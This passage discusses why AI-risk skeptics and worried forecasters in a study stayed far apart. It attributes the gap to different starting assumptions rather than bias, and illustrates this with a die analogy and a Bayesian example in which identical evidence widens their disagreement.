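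It argues, however, that people would follow their peers mainly for information. If a careful forecaster you trust suddenly becomes much more worried, she has probably learned something. This ordinary deference can be reasonable even when it keeps two groups from agreeing.

The groups also disagreed consistently about things other than AI, which suggests that they started from different assumptions. The skeptics began from the observation that the world rarely changes fast, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group began from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was readier to follow such arguments. Neither starting point is obviously irrational. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a related point with a die that a person has only partly seen. If one side definitely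 has a star and as many as four could, then 1/6 and 4/6 are both reasonable answers, the first to how much support there is for rolling a star and the second to how possible it is.

People with different starting points can respond identically to evidence and still not converge. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worrier puts it at 25%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The skeptic should move to about 1% and the worrier to about 77%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to 76. To reach the worrier's original 25%, the skeptic would have needed evidence more than 30 times as strong.

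On balance, different assumptions explain the study's results better than bias alone. The groups understood each other's arguments, agreed about much of the long-term future and gave reasons that matched their numbers. But people may pick up their assumptions from friends and colleagues. Someone who spends years among people who admire long theoretical arguments will probably learn to trust such arguments, just as someone who wins forecasting contests by betting on slow change will learn to expect it.

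The institute has suggested studying whether the same difference appears in debates on other subjects, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. Researchers could give both groups multi-step arguments on subjects where neither community has a position, such as shipping costs or crop diseases. If the worried participants still found these arguments more convincing, loyalty to a view about AI couldn't be the reason. If the difference disappeared, social bias would become a much more likely explanation for why 22 people barely changed their minds after two months of argument.
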